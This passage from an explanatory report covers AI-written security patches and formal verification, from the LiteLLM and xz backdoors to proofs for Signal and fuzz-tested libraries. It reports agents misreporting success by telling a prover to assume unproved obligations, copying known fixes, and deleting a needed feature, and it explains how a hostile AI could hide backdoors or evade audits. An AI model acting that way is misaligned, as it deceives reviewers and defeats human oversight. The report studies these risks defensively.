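Bad patches also reach users. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies use to connect their software to AI models. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), two of its functions for previewing a server's settings let anyone with a valid key run any command by including it in those settings. Version 1.83.7 restricted the functions to administrators. The Swedish news site etn.se reports that researchers at the security company TrendAI got around the patch in less than a second, and that the project's version history showed that AI had helped write it. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw. TrendAI found 4,459 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet. 65% had not installed the patch, and the rest were still not fully protected. People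 write incomplete patches too, and one case is not enough to conclude that AI does so more often.

### When the agent can find the answer

An agent can pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out. Le and colleagues saw this happen in three ways, in runs that did not count towards their main results. One agent searched the web and fetched the maintainers' fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history and copied an earlier fix almost line for line. A third read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch, and its changes matched that patch exactly. Success of this kind is poor evidence of how the agent will handle a flaw that nobody has fixed, even though searching the history is a sensible way for a developer to get a working patch.

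Models may also remember fixes from their training data. On an older set of tasks, Shen and colleagues found that 25% of agents' patches were extremely similar to the historical patches. Some of this similarity could be coincidence, since there may be only one natural way to write a length check. For PatchBench, they moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, and the share of near-copies dropped almost to zero.

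Showing the agent the check has a similar effect. When Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 the test program that triggered each flaw in their Go projects, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 69% to 95%, but the share of maintainers' tests it passed rose only from 42% to 48%. A reviewer should therefore hide some of the crashing variants and behavioural tests from the agent that writes the patch, so that the results remain informative.

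Tests can also reject good patches. One agent wrote a correct fix and, as instructed, added a test. That test clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the grading program recorded a failure. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before grading, which also stops an agent from weakening a test to pass it.

### Backdoors that tests miss

So far the bad patches look like honest mistakes. A hostile author could instead add a backdoor, a deliberate flaw that someone who knows about it can exploit later. Tests are much worse at finding backdoors than mistakes because they check only a sample of a program's behaviour, and the author can choose a trigger that the sample will almost certainly miss.

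Suppose a fraction *p* of all possible inputs triggers a fault. The chance that at least one of *n* random tests triggers it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Ten minutes of fuzzing at 1,000 inputs a second gives 600,000 tests. If an accidental bug affects one input in 10,000, those tests are practically certain to find it. If a backdoor opens only when the input contains one particular 64-bit number, *p* is 1 in 2^64, and the same tests have about one chance in 30 trillion of finding it. Running a billion tests a second for a year would raise that to about one chance in 600.

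Fuzzers do better than random guessing because they track which parts of the program each input reaches and modify the inputs that get furthest. They can often find an input that passes a simple comparison with a fixed number. The author can prevent this by having the program check a hash of the input or a digital signature, so that a near miss gives the fuzzer no more information than any other wrong guess.

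In the best-known case, a person or group using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making useful contributions to xz Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux servers through their remote login service. Ordinary testing had practically no chance of triggering the backdoor without the key. Part of the code was in files that looked like test data, and a script that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public source history. An engineer, Andres Freund, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

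Reading the source would have shown only part of that attack. Lupa.cz's *Zatímco se řešily chyby v PHP, útočníci propašovali malware* reports the same problem with LiteLLM in October 2026, when attackers compromised the release process and put password-stealing code into a new version without changing the ordinary source code. Anyone who has reviewed a patch should therefore build the program from the source they reviewed.

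A hostile AI may not need a secret trigger, because it could stop the reported crash and leave another route to the same flaw open. Of the 81 Codex patches in PatchBench that stopped the original crash but failed later checks, 41 had only an incomplete check near the crash, and nothing suggests that Codex intended this. A deliberate failure of this kind would not stand out among so many accidental ones. The studies' error rates come from models that were presumably trying to succeed, so they don't measure how often a model trying to deceive reviewers would get a bad patch accepted.

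### Making patches easier to check

A reviewer can make deception harder by restricting what a patch may contain, most simply by limiting its size. A strange comparison or an unexplained constant is easier to notice in a short patch. Shen and colleagues reviewed Codex patches that had passed all their automatic checks and found that 7.1% left part of the cause unfixed. These patches also changed more of the program's surrounding state than they needed to, in ways the test inputs never exercised. The researchers removed every change unrelated to the flaw from their own correct patches, and a maintainer can require an AI to do the same. But a short patch can still be wrong, as the check added to mruby was, and all six flaws in the FLAWED study needed changes in several places.

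A template also restricts the form of the patch. For example, a project might let an AI add only a length check that returns an error the rest of the program already handles. A simple program can confirm that a patch fits the template. Such a patch cannot open a network connection or give anyone new rights, so the main remaining danger is that it rejects valid input or fails to stop the attack. Differential testing can catch wrongly rejected input, and crashing variants can show that the attack still works. However, many flaws need other kinds of repair. One component of Atlantis, a leading system in DARPA's competition, is allowed to change only one function per patch. Shen and colleagues think such restrictions helped the weaker models of 2025 but now hold back better ones.

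Removing a feature is easier to check than repairing it, because an attacker cannot use code that is no longer there. Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM users who could not upgrade were advised to do something similar by blocking the preview functions altogether. But an AI should not decide alone to remove a feature. In PatchBench, an agent stopped a crash in nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracts information about encrypted connections, a feature that users need. Deleting code can also create a vulnerability if the deleted lines were a security check. The people who run the software have to decide whether they can do without the feature, and a reviewer has to confirm that the patch removes nothing else.

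If a repair is unavoidable, a second author, either a person or an AI from another developer, can write the patch again from the bug report and the tests without seeing the first version. Using the rewrite removes any backdoor in the first patch, but the project then depends on the second author. Alternatively, a reviewer can compare the two versions and ask why a condition appears in only one of them. Running both on the same inputs helps catch ordinary mistakes, but it will miss a rare trigger for the same reason that other tests do.

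Agreement between two AI-written patches is weaker evidence of correctness than it appears, because AI models learn from much of the same public code and make similar mistakes. Among patches that stopped the crash but failed later checks, a little over half added an incomplete check near the crash. The share was about the same for Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, and OpenHands (an open-source agent) with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two copies of the same model are even less independent, and if one would plant a backdoor, the other might plant the same one.

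## Proving that code meets its specification

A proof can cover all of a program's inputs, while a test covers only some of them. In deductive verification, a tool takes a program and its specification and generates logical statements. If they are all true, the program meets the specification. In late 2026, two projects used AI systems to write such proofs for widely used software, down to its machine instructions.

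### Turning code into logical statements

Suppose a server keeps 64 bytes of data in a block of memory called *buffer* and lets clients request part of it. A client sends an offset (the position to start from) and a length (the number of bytes wanted), both as 32-bit numbers that cannot be negative. The server copies the requested bytes into another block called *output*:

```
if offset + length <= 64:
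    i = 0
    while i < length:
        output[i] = buffer[offset + i]
        i = i + 1
    return OK
else:
    return ERROR
```

A function's specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition lists what must be true when the function starts, and the caller has to ensure it. Here, both blocks must have room for 64 bytes and must not overlap. The postcondition lists what the function guarantees when it finishes. If the requested bytes all lie inside *buffer*, the function returns OK and *output* begins with exactly those bytes. Otherwise it returns ERROR and copies nothing.

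The loop can run any number of times, so a proof cannot follow each pass separately. Instead, whoever writes the proof supplies an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. A suitable invariant here is that *i* is at most *length* and the first *i* bytes of *output* are correct.

From all this the tool generates the proof obligations, which are the statements that someone has to prove:

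- The invariant is true at the start. This is trivial, because *i* is 0 and the loop has copied nothing.
- If the invariant is true before a pass, it is true after it.
- When the loop ends, *i* equals *length*, so the invariant implies the postcondition.
- Every read is inside *buffer*, so *offset* + *i* is always less than 64.
- Every write is inside *output*, so *i* is always less than 64.
- The loop ends. The number of bytes left to copy falls by one on each pass.

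When one function calls another, the proof of the calling function uses only the specification of the function it calls, so a long proof breaks up into many short ones. The verification company Theorem showed how much this helps AI in *lf-lean*, a project in which AI models translated the 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean, and proved each translation equivalent to the original. Most statements build on earlier ones. Models that had to handle more than nine earlier statements at once never succeeded. When Theorem let them rely on earlier translations that they had already verified, they completed 97% of the statements without human help.

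### A bounds check that wraps around

The function above has a bug. A 32-bit number can be at most 4,294,967,295, and a larger sum wraps around and starts again from 0. The table shows what happens for a length of 10.

| Offset | True sum | 32-bit sum | The check's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Accept | Accept |
| 54 | 64 | 64 | Accept | Accept |
| 55 | 65 | 65 | Reject | Reject |
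| 1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 1,000,010 | Reject | Reject |
| 4,294,967,290 | 4,294,967,300 | 4 | Accept | Reject |

In the last row the check passes, and the function starts reading about four gigabytes beyond the start of *buffer*. It may crash, or it may send the client some other part of the server's memory.

A careful tester would probably try the first four rows, including the two on either side of the limit, and the check handles all four correctly. With a length of 10, it wrongly accepts only ten of the 4.3 billion possible offsets. Overall, it is wrong for about one in 66 million pairs of offset and length, so 600,000 random tests would have less than a 1% chance of finding the bug. Many fuzzers try numbers close to the maximum and might do better, but only if the rest of the request is valid enough for the program to reach the check.

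The proof fails at the obligation that every read is inside *buffer*. The check establishes only that the wrapped sum is at most 64, but the proof needs the true sum to be at most 64, which does not follow. If the tool passes the obligation to a solver, the solver can return the last row of the table as a counterexample. The obligation about writes fails too. If the offset is 10 and the length is 4,294,967,290, the sum again wraps to 4, and the function writes far past the end of *output*.

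The corrected check has two conditions and never adds the two numbers:

```
length <= 64 and offset <= 64 - length
```

The program has to test the length before it subtracts, because with a length of 100 the subtraction would itself wrap and give 4,294,967,260. Once the program has checked that *length* is at most 64, 64 − *length* lies between 0 and 64 and cannot wrap. Adding *length* to both sides of the other condition gives *offset* + *length* ≤ 64 in ordinary arithmetic. Since *i* is less than *length*, *offset* + *i* is less than 64, so every read is inside *buffer*. Since *length* is at most 64, every write is inside *output*. This argument covers all 2^64 pairs of offset and length, which would take more than 500 years to test at a billion pairs a second.

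### Programs that never crash and are still wrong

Proving the last three obligations in the list shows that the function stays within its memory bounds and terminates. Many verification projects prove only this, or something close to it, because these properties are the same for every program and nobody has to write down what the program should do. But a version of the function that always returned ERROR would satisfy all three obligations, as would one that copied the wrong bytes from inside *buffer*. The OpenSC patch that rejected every valid name and the wolfSSL code that decrypted forged messages might well have passed this kind of proof.

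Full functional correctness means the program also gives the right answer for every input. For the corrected function, this requires proving that the check never rejects a valid request. If *offset* + *length* is at most 64 in ordinary arithmetic, then *length* is at most 64 and *offset* is at most 64 − *length*, so the check accepts.

Proving functional correctness requires a precise statement of what the code should compute, and for most software nobody has written one. Cryptography is an exception because its algorithms have published standards. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers working on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, turn a standard into a formal specification. They then translate the library's Rust code into a mathematical model and prove that the model matches the specification, with AI agents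 helping. According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), the team has released code, specifications and proofs for two algorithms, ML-KEM and SHA-3.

### What people have to read

When an AI does the proving, people approve the specification, the AI writes the code and the proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the result. Nobody has to trust the AI's invariants, because a false or overly weak invariant makes at least one obligation impossible to prove, and the checker rejects the attempt. People do have to read the preconditions and any other assumptions. If an AI could add the precondition that *offset* and *length* are both at most 64, the faulty check would pass verification because sums that small never wrap, but clients could still send larger numbers.

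Besides checking that a proof is valid, Theorem's grading program has to check that the proof establishes the exact statement the AI received and relies on no extra assumptions. To reduce the amount of specification that people read, Theorem's researchers wrote and reviewed one program that generates the specification for any translation, instead of writing 1,276 specifications. An error in such a program affects every specification it generates. Under a simple definition of equivalence, for example, any two true statements would have been equivalent, and the single word "True" would have counted as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem used a stricter definition that also compares the statements' structure.

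A precise statement of what to prove also helps an AI find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model old versions of four open-source projects with 21 known logic bugs. By attempting informal proofs of correctness, the model found eight of the bugs when it had to work out which rule the code should follow, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. With ordinary code review, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it. The comparison exaggerates the benefit because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the bug broke, while someone writing a specification for new code does not know which line of it will matter.

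Until recently, AI systems also needed help with the proof itself. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the work as a whole.

### Why prove the machine code

The SymCrypt proofs are about source code, which a compiler translates into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a processor runs. A compiler mistake can give the binary a flaw that the source does not have, and a tampered compiler could add a backdoor. Anyone who relies on a proof about source code therefore has to trust the compiler and any supporting code it adds. The blog post *who watches the watchers* describes a flaw in such supporting code. A Claude agent ran 105 million fuzzing tests on a compression program that its developers had proved correct in Lean. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code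 but did find one in Lean's own runtime, which the program needs to run.

One remedy is to use a compiler that has been proved correct, but few exist. In its research notes, zkSecurity, which needs very fast code, considers two of them unsuitable. It rules out CompCert where speed matters, and CakeML's output spends time on automatic memory management. For Rust, it identifies the step from correct Rust code to correct machine code as the bottleneck.

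The alternative is to prove that the binary itself meets the specification. This requires a mathematical model of the processor, which defines how each instruction changes the registers (the processor's small internal stores) and the memory. The specification describes the registers and memory before the first instruction and after the last one. If the compiler left out the test on *length* in the corrected bounds check, whether through a bug or by design, no instruction in the binary would rule out a large value, and the obligation about reads could not be proved. Programmers still use the compiler, but nobody can complete a valid proof if it introduces a fault that breaks the specification.

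The processor model replaces the compiler in the trusted computing base. The Ethereum Foundation supports work on verifying programs for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. It lists the remaining trusted parts as the proof assistant's logic and kernel, and the specifications, including the official description of RISC-V instructions. If the model wrongly described addition as never wrapping, the faulty bounds check would pass verification. The physical processor also has to behave as the model describes.

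A proof about a binary applies only to that file. A user can compare hashes to confirm that the file on their machine is the one the proof covers. But if the developers change a line of source code, or compile the same code for another type of processor, the new binary needs its own proof.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a joint project with Theorem. Instead of writing a separate specification for each program, the team started from existing fuzz tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software, using small test programs that pass generated data to a library. Each run shows that the library handled one input without crashing. Extending that claim from one input to every input turns the test into a theorem.

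Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points (places where a test program calls into a library) in 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false. The theorems cover all inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them.

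The team worked with binaries for RISC-V processors. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, and about 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 instructions, which is more than 30 lines per instruction. People could not read that much, but they did not need to because Rocq checked the proofs.

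People still contributed a good deal. The property came from existing fuzz tests, and the post has 15 named authors. But once the team could reliably turn a test into a theorem, it could apply the method to every library, much as Theorem did with its textbook translations.

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. A failed proof attempt can lead to a bug because it points to the instruction and the condition that cannot be proved. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several examples:

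- In a decompression routine, a counter could drop below zero, wrap around and cause a write outside the allowed memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 megabytes, on a machine with more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers rarely try such large inputs because each one takes so long to run.
- One library read outside its memory only after a particular sequence of operations on files.
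- A logic error let a user get around a restriction on loading files.

The team also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude fixed the bugs it found before proving the code, so the theorems apply only to the corrected versions, and users who have not installed the fixes are not protected. A proof that a program never crashes also does not show that a fix left everything else working, so maintainers still need the behavioural tests described in the previous section.

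The proofs also cover only programs that run a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) in a simplified model of Linux, with all the library code they need included in the binary. Most phones and servers use Arm or x86 processors and run binaries that these theorems do not cover. The proofs are still good evidence about those binaries, because a bug in the source code would usually affect every version, but a compiler fault could affect only one. The theorems are also limited to the functions that a fuzz test calls, with the settings it uses. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic itself stresses that verified software is not free of all errors.

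In one case the project went further and proved functional correctness. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard. As with SymCrypt, this was possible because a written specification already existed.

### Verifying Signal's encryption

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that it had used to verify part of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The agents prove much stronger properties than the absence of crashes. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that the proofs cover two parts of the encryption:

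- PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key even when one of them is offline.
- The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the key, so that someone who steals the current key cannot work out earlier ones and, under certain conditions, loses access to later messages.

DeepMind proved that this code keeps messages confidential, authenticates the people in the conversation, and protects messages sent before and after certain temporary break-ins.

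Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different roles, such as writing specifications and proving theorems. The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, defined in Lean the instructions and memory of AArch64 (the 64-bit Arm design used in most phones) and the behaviour of Linux processes. People and agents then drafted the specifications for Signal's cryptography. This stage produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean, which set out the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect that reasoning to the individual instructions of the binary. Both parts are necessary, because the code is secure only if the protocol is secure and the code implements it faithfully.

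The result depends on people trusting about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions, about 0.4% of the total. It also depends on assumptions about cryptography. The proofs replace low-level components, such as basic encryption functions, with contracts that state how each component behaves, so a bug inside a component could go unnoticed. PQXDH is designed to keep messages secret even from an attacker with a quantum computer, but its authentication still relies on a problem that is hard only for ordinary computers.

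ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the researchers spent most of their effort on specifications rather than proofs, and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then audited the proof and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to examine again. If the agents might be hostile, this audit adds little protection, since an agent could leave a weakened definition unmarked. The experts' reading of the specifications matters much more, and it has to include the machine definitions.

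The project took four weeks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation made the analysis faster. Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, describes some of that work in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. It had helped prove that the core of Signal's new post-quantum code never panics (halts because of an internal error) and meets some correctness goals. Those proofs were about the Rust source, and Signal's developers rerun them whenever the code changes.

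DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the verified code. That could mean the code is good, or that the specifications are too weak to rule out real attacks. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents were not skilled enough. But two known bugs are a small sample, and a specification can rule out both and still omit a property that users need.

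DeepMind is publishing the specifications and proofs, so others can check them in Lean without trusting Google or its agents. The proof covers one build of libsignal, for Linux on Arm. It does not cover the rest of the Signal app or other companies' apps. WhatsApp uses the same protocol but is not covered, although ETV Bharat's headline includes it. Tom's Hardware points out that the proof would probably not detect code added to the Signal app to copy messages before encryption.

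## Reviewing what the specification leaves out

A proof covers every input, but it establishes only what the specification requires. The specification for the bounds-checking function in the previous section required *output* to begin with the requested bytes but put no condition on the rest of that block. So a version that copied the requested bytes and then filled the rest of *output* with part of the server's private key would pass. If the calling code sent the whole block to the client, the client would receive that part of the key. Adding a line that requires the rest of *output* to stay unchanged would rule this out, but someone has to notice that the line is missing.

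A program can pass its proof and still be faulty for several reasons:

- The specification states the wrong requirement, perhaps because its source contains an error.
- The requirement is so weak that a useless program satisfies it.
- The proof covers one part of the program, and the fault is in another.
- The proof assumes something false about the environment, such as the supporting code or the hardware.
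- The specification never mentions a property that users need, such as keeping secrets from someone who measures how long the program takes.

### Wrong keys that passed every proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. The agents used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 to produce encryption algorithms, network protocols and a messaging client. The proof tool, GNATprove, confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations. About a tenth of them were for a data structure that a person had written.

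That total combines strong claims with weak ones. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and the key-exchange algorithm X25519, GNATprove confirmed that the code computes the right result. For every protocol and every algorithm meant to resist quantum computers, it confirmed only that the code runs without errors such as overflow or reading outside an array.

One of the protocols was SSH, which people use to log in to remote machines. Once the two sides share a secret, each side derives its encryption keys by joining four values in a fixed order and hashing the result:

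```
SSH standard:   HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
Agent's code:   HASH(K, X, H, session_id)
```

*K* is the shared secret, *H* is a hash of the opening exchange, and *X* is a letter that identifies which key to derive. The agent had swapped *H* and *X*. GNATprove confirmed all 1,190 obligations for the SSH code because none of them concerned the order of these values. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, also succeeded because that stage does not use the derived keys. The connection then failed at the first encrypted packet. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated normally, so testing the program against itself would not have exposed the mistake.

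The agents made another mistake in FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant algorithms. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and their encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code passed the official tests for that size and failed those for the larger ones. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. But the paper lists FrodoKEM only as free of run-time errors, so the proof apparently did not cover whether the encoding was correct.

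Published standards can be wrong too. The agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* based their checkers' specifications on the standard that defines the input language of many solvers. One of its definitions has a misplaced parenthesis. Another passage, if read literally, gives different results from the solver z3 on 12,867 inputs. A specification copied exactly from the standard would therefore have been wrong.

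### Unproved code around proved code

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original:

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, whereas an attacker can send any file. The agents also proved other properties of the compression code, so these are gaps in the theorem rather than in the whole program. Still, a reader who saw only this theorem could easily overestimate what it guarantees.

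The faults found by the fuzzing test mentioned in the previous section were outside the proofs. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test. Its author first removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification would not lead the Claude agent to give up. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours.

It found that a 156-byte ZIP file could crash lean-zip. The file's header listed the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the size of the file. The agents that built lean-zip had proved nothing about the part that reads ZIP headers.

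The memory error in Lean's runtime was the same kind of mistake as the faulty bounds check in the previous section. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data than that into them. The flaw affected other Lean programs too.

The clean result for the proved code is good evidence that the proofs were worthwhile. But attackers can choose which part of a program to attack, so what the proofs cover matters as much as how strong they are. In Philipp's collection, for example, the proofs do not cover the code that obtains random numbers or the code that handles network connections. GNATprove checks that the rest of the program uses this code according to its contracts, but not that the code fulfils them. A predictable source of random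 numbers would make the encryption keys guessable without invalidating any proof.

Commercial products can have similar problems. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports sixteen vulnerabilities in six projects from CE Labs, which advertises its cryptographic code as formally verified. The vulnerabilities include bugs in unverified wrappers, wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. An axiom is a statement that a proof assumes to be true, and a contradictory axiom makes it possible to prove anything. In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Kobeissi argues that such libraries give their users false assurance.

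CE Labs wrote in February that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), also from Symbolic Software, disputes this. A bug in an unverified wrapper is consistent with CE Labs' statement, but a wrong specification or a false proof is a fault in the verification itself. The bug count comes from a critic in an open quarrel with the vendor. Even so, a buyer should ask which functions the proofs cover and which properties they establish, because the label "formally verified" doesn't specify either.

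### A backdoor that the specification permits

A program can return the right answer for every input and still reveal a secret. Suppose a function compares a guessed password with the real one, letter by letter, and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right. An attacker who can measure the difference precisely can work out a password of eight lower-case letters one letter at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. Without the timing, there are about 209 billion possibilities. A proof of functional correctness does not exclude this attack, since the function's answers are all correct.

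That leak could be an accident, but a hostile author could use the same freedom on purpose. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* gives an example from its own verified checker, which examines proofs that a set of logical constraints has no solution. The checker's specification requires soundness:

```
if the checker accepts a proof for constraints F, then F has no solution
```

The specification places no condition on when the checker may reject a proof. A checker could therefore work normally until a secret pattern appeared in the input, then reject valid proofs, and still satisfy the specification. Suppose a company installs a security update only if this checker accepts the accompanying proof. Someone who knew the pattern could block an urgent update, and the checker's own correctness theorem would still be true. A checker that sent a copy of every input to an outsider would also satisfy the theorem.

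The researchers did not build either backdoor. They argue from the wording of the theorem and from what their automatic safeguards check. Fourteen worked examples and a set of benchmarks require the checker to accept particular valid proofs, but those proofs would not activate a secret trigger.

Requiring the checker to accept every proof that follows the format's rules, a property called completeness, would rule out the secret rejections. Preventing the checker from leaking its input needs a separate requirement. The original design deliberately leaves completeness out, which is reasonable if rejections are occasional accidents, but much less so if an attacker can choose when they happen.

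A stricter remedy is to allow the AI only one answer. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests requiring a proof that the AI's solution is correct and that no other solution is. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it could not hide a message in its choice among several good solutions. Few defensive tasks have a single correct answer, though, and a vulnerability usually has many acceptable patches. The AI could also decline at the worst moment, much like the checker with the secret trigger.

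### How to review a specification

People first write the specification, or at least read and approve it. They compare it with its source, such as a published standard, and examine every precondition and axiom. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, the specification was about 5,100 lines, while the agents wrote roughly 132,000 lines of proofs and code. Philipp considers checking the specification against the standard the main duty left to people. This checking is also becoming a larger share of the work. Supervising the agent that wrote FrodoKEM took about six hours, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. This single comparison suggests that specifications could soon accumulate faster than people can read them.

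The AI that writes the code must not be able to change or avoid the approved specification. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some obligations, it told GNATprove to assume they were true and reported success. A person noticed, and the agent's instructions were changed to ban this. The agent later excluded code from the proof in many places instead. Banning all exclusions was impractical because some code, such as network connection code, has to be outside the proof. A person therefore still has to review the exclusions.

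In the zero-trust design, software blocks the agents' attempts to edit an approved specification. An agent that thinks the specification is unworkable can submit evidence, but someone else decides. When the researchers tried three forbidden edits, two succeeded because the block covered editing tools but not ordinary system commands. They fixed that gap and added tests for it.

Next, reviewers look for counterexamples, which are bad programs that the specification allows or good ones that it forbids. This search finds faults that a general reading can miss. One specification in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* went through six independent reviews and failed four of them, although the automatic validator reported complete success each time. In the fourth review, a reviewer constructed a false claim that the system accepted as fully checked. The researchers turned each counterexample into a permanent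 test case that the system must reject. But the AI reviewers came from the same model family as the agents whose work they reviewed, so they may have missed some of the same faults.

Mutation testing automates part of this search. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, and the reviewer tries to prove that each altered version meets the specification. If a harmful change still passes, the specification is missing a requirement. The table shows this method applied to the corrected bounds-checking function with three increasingly strong specifications.

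| Change to the function | Memory safety and termination only | Also the correct result | Also leaves the rest of *output* unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring back the check that wraps around | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reject requests for all 64 bytes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Always copy from the start of *buffer* | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Put part of a secret key in the unused part of *output* | Passes | Passes | Fails |
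| Take longer when the data contains a zero | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last change passes all three because none of them mentions time. The table also shows a weakness of the method. A tool that swaps "less than" for "less than or equal to" will produce the change in the second row by itself, but it is unlikely to produce the one in the fourth, so someone has to think of the more devious changes.

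In the zero-trust project, an automatic tool produced 492 altered programs that compiled, and verification rejected 396 of them (80.5%). Some of the rest behaved exactly like the original, and others only made a checker reject more valid proofs, which the specification allows. The researchers also made six changes by hand to the code that reports the verdict, and all six passed verification, including one that made a checker print "verified" every time it rejected a proof. After the researchers extended the proof to cover this reporting step, all six changes failed verification.

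Finally, the reviewers write down each property that is still missing and make it a requirement. They can ask whether the program must accept every valid input, what else it may change, what its outputs or running time may reveal, and how much memory a hostile input can make it use. Asking the last question would have exposed the fault in lean-zip's archive reader.

Some of these properties need a check other than a proof. Philipp used two measuring tools to test whether running time depended on secret data, and the agents' code had to pass. Such a test can miss a leak that its inputs never trigger, but it is much better than no check. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both, so it also helps to use test data from standards bodies and to try the code against other people's software. Philipp also proposes that standards bodies publish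 their standards in a form that proof tools can read, which would have made the swapped SSH values fail a proof.

None of this can establish that a specification is complete. A proof compares one formal statement with another, and what people want from a program is not a formal statement until someone writes it down.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Some researchers want to prove that machines acting in the physical world are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose hardware that will not operate without a valid proof of safety. Drones would not fly and machines that make DNA would not run without one. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker, and people would keep control of the specification. They argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, and that a powerful enough attacker may find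 a flaw in a system that has no proof of safety.

"Impossible" has an exact meaning for a digital program, but a proof about a physical machine concerns a mathematical model of it, and an attacker may be able to do something the model omits. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled", but they also list bounding the errors in such models as an unsolved problem.

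Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) develop the idea further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their design has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The guarantee is always relative to the world model, and it can limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. They argue that testing alone cannot give such assurance, because testers can miss serious failures and an AI may behave differently when it detects a test. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

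Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that engineering models of this kind produce estimates, not guarantees. Engineers proved properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. It would also be impossible to measure a body precisely enough to start such a simulation.

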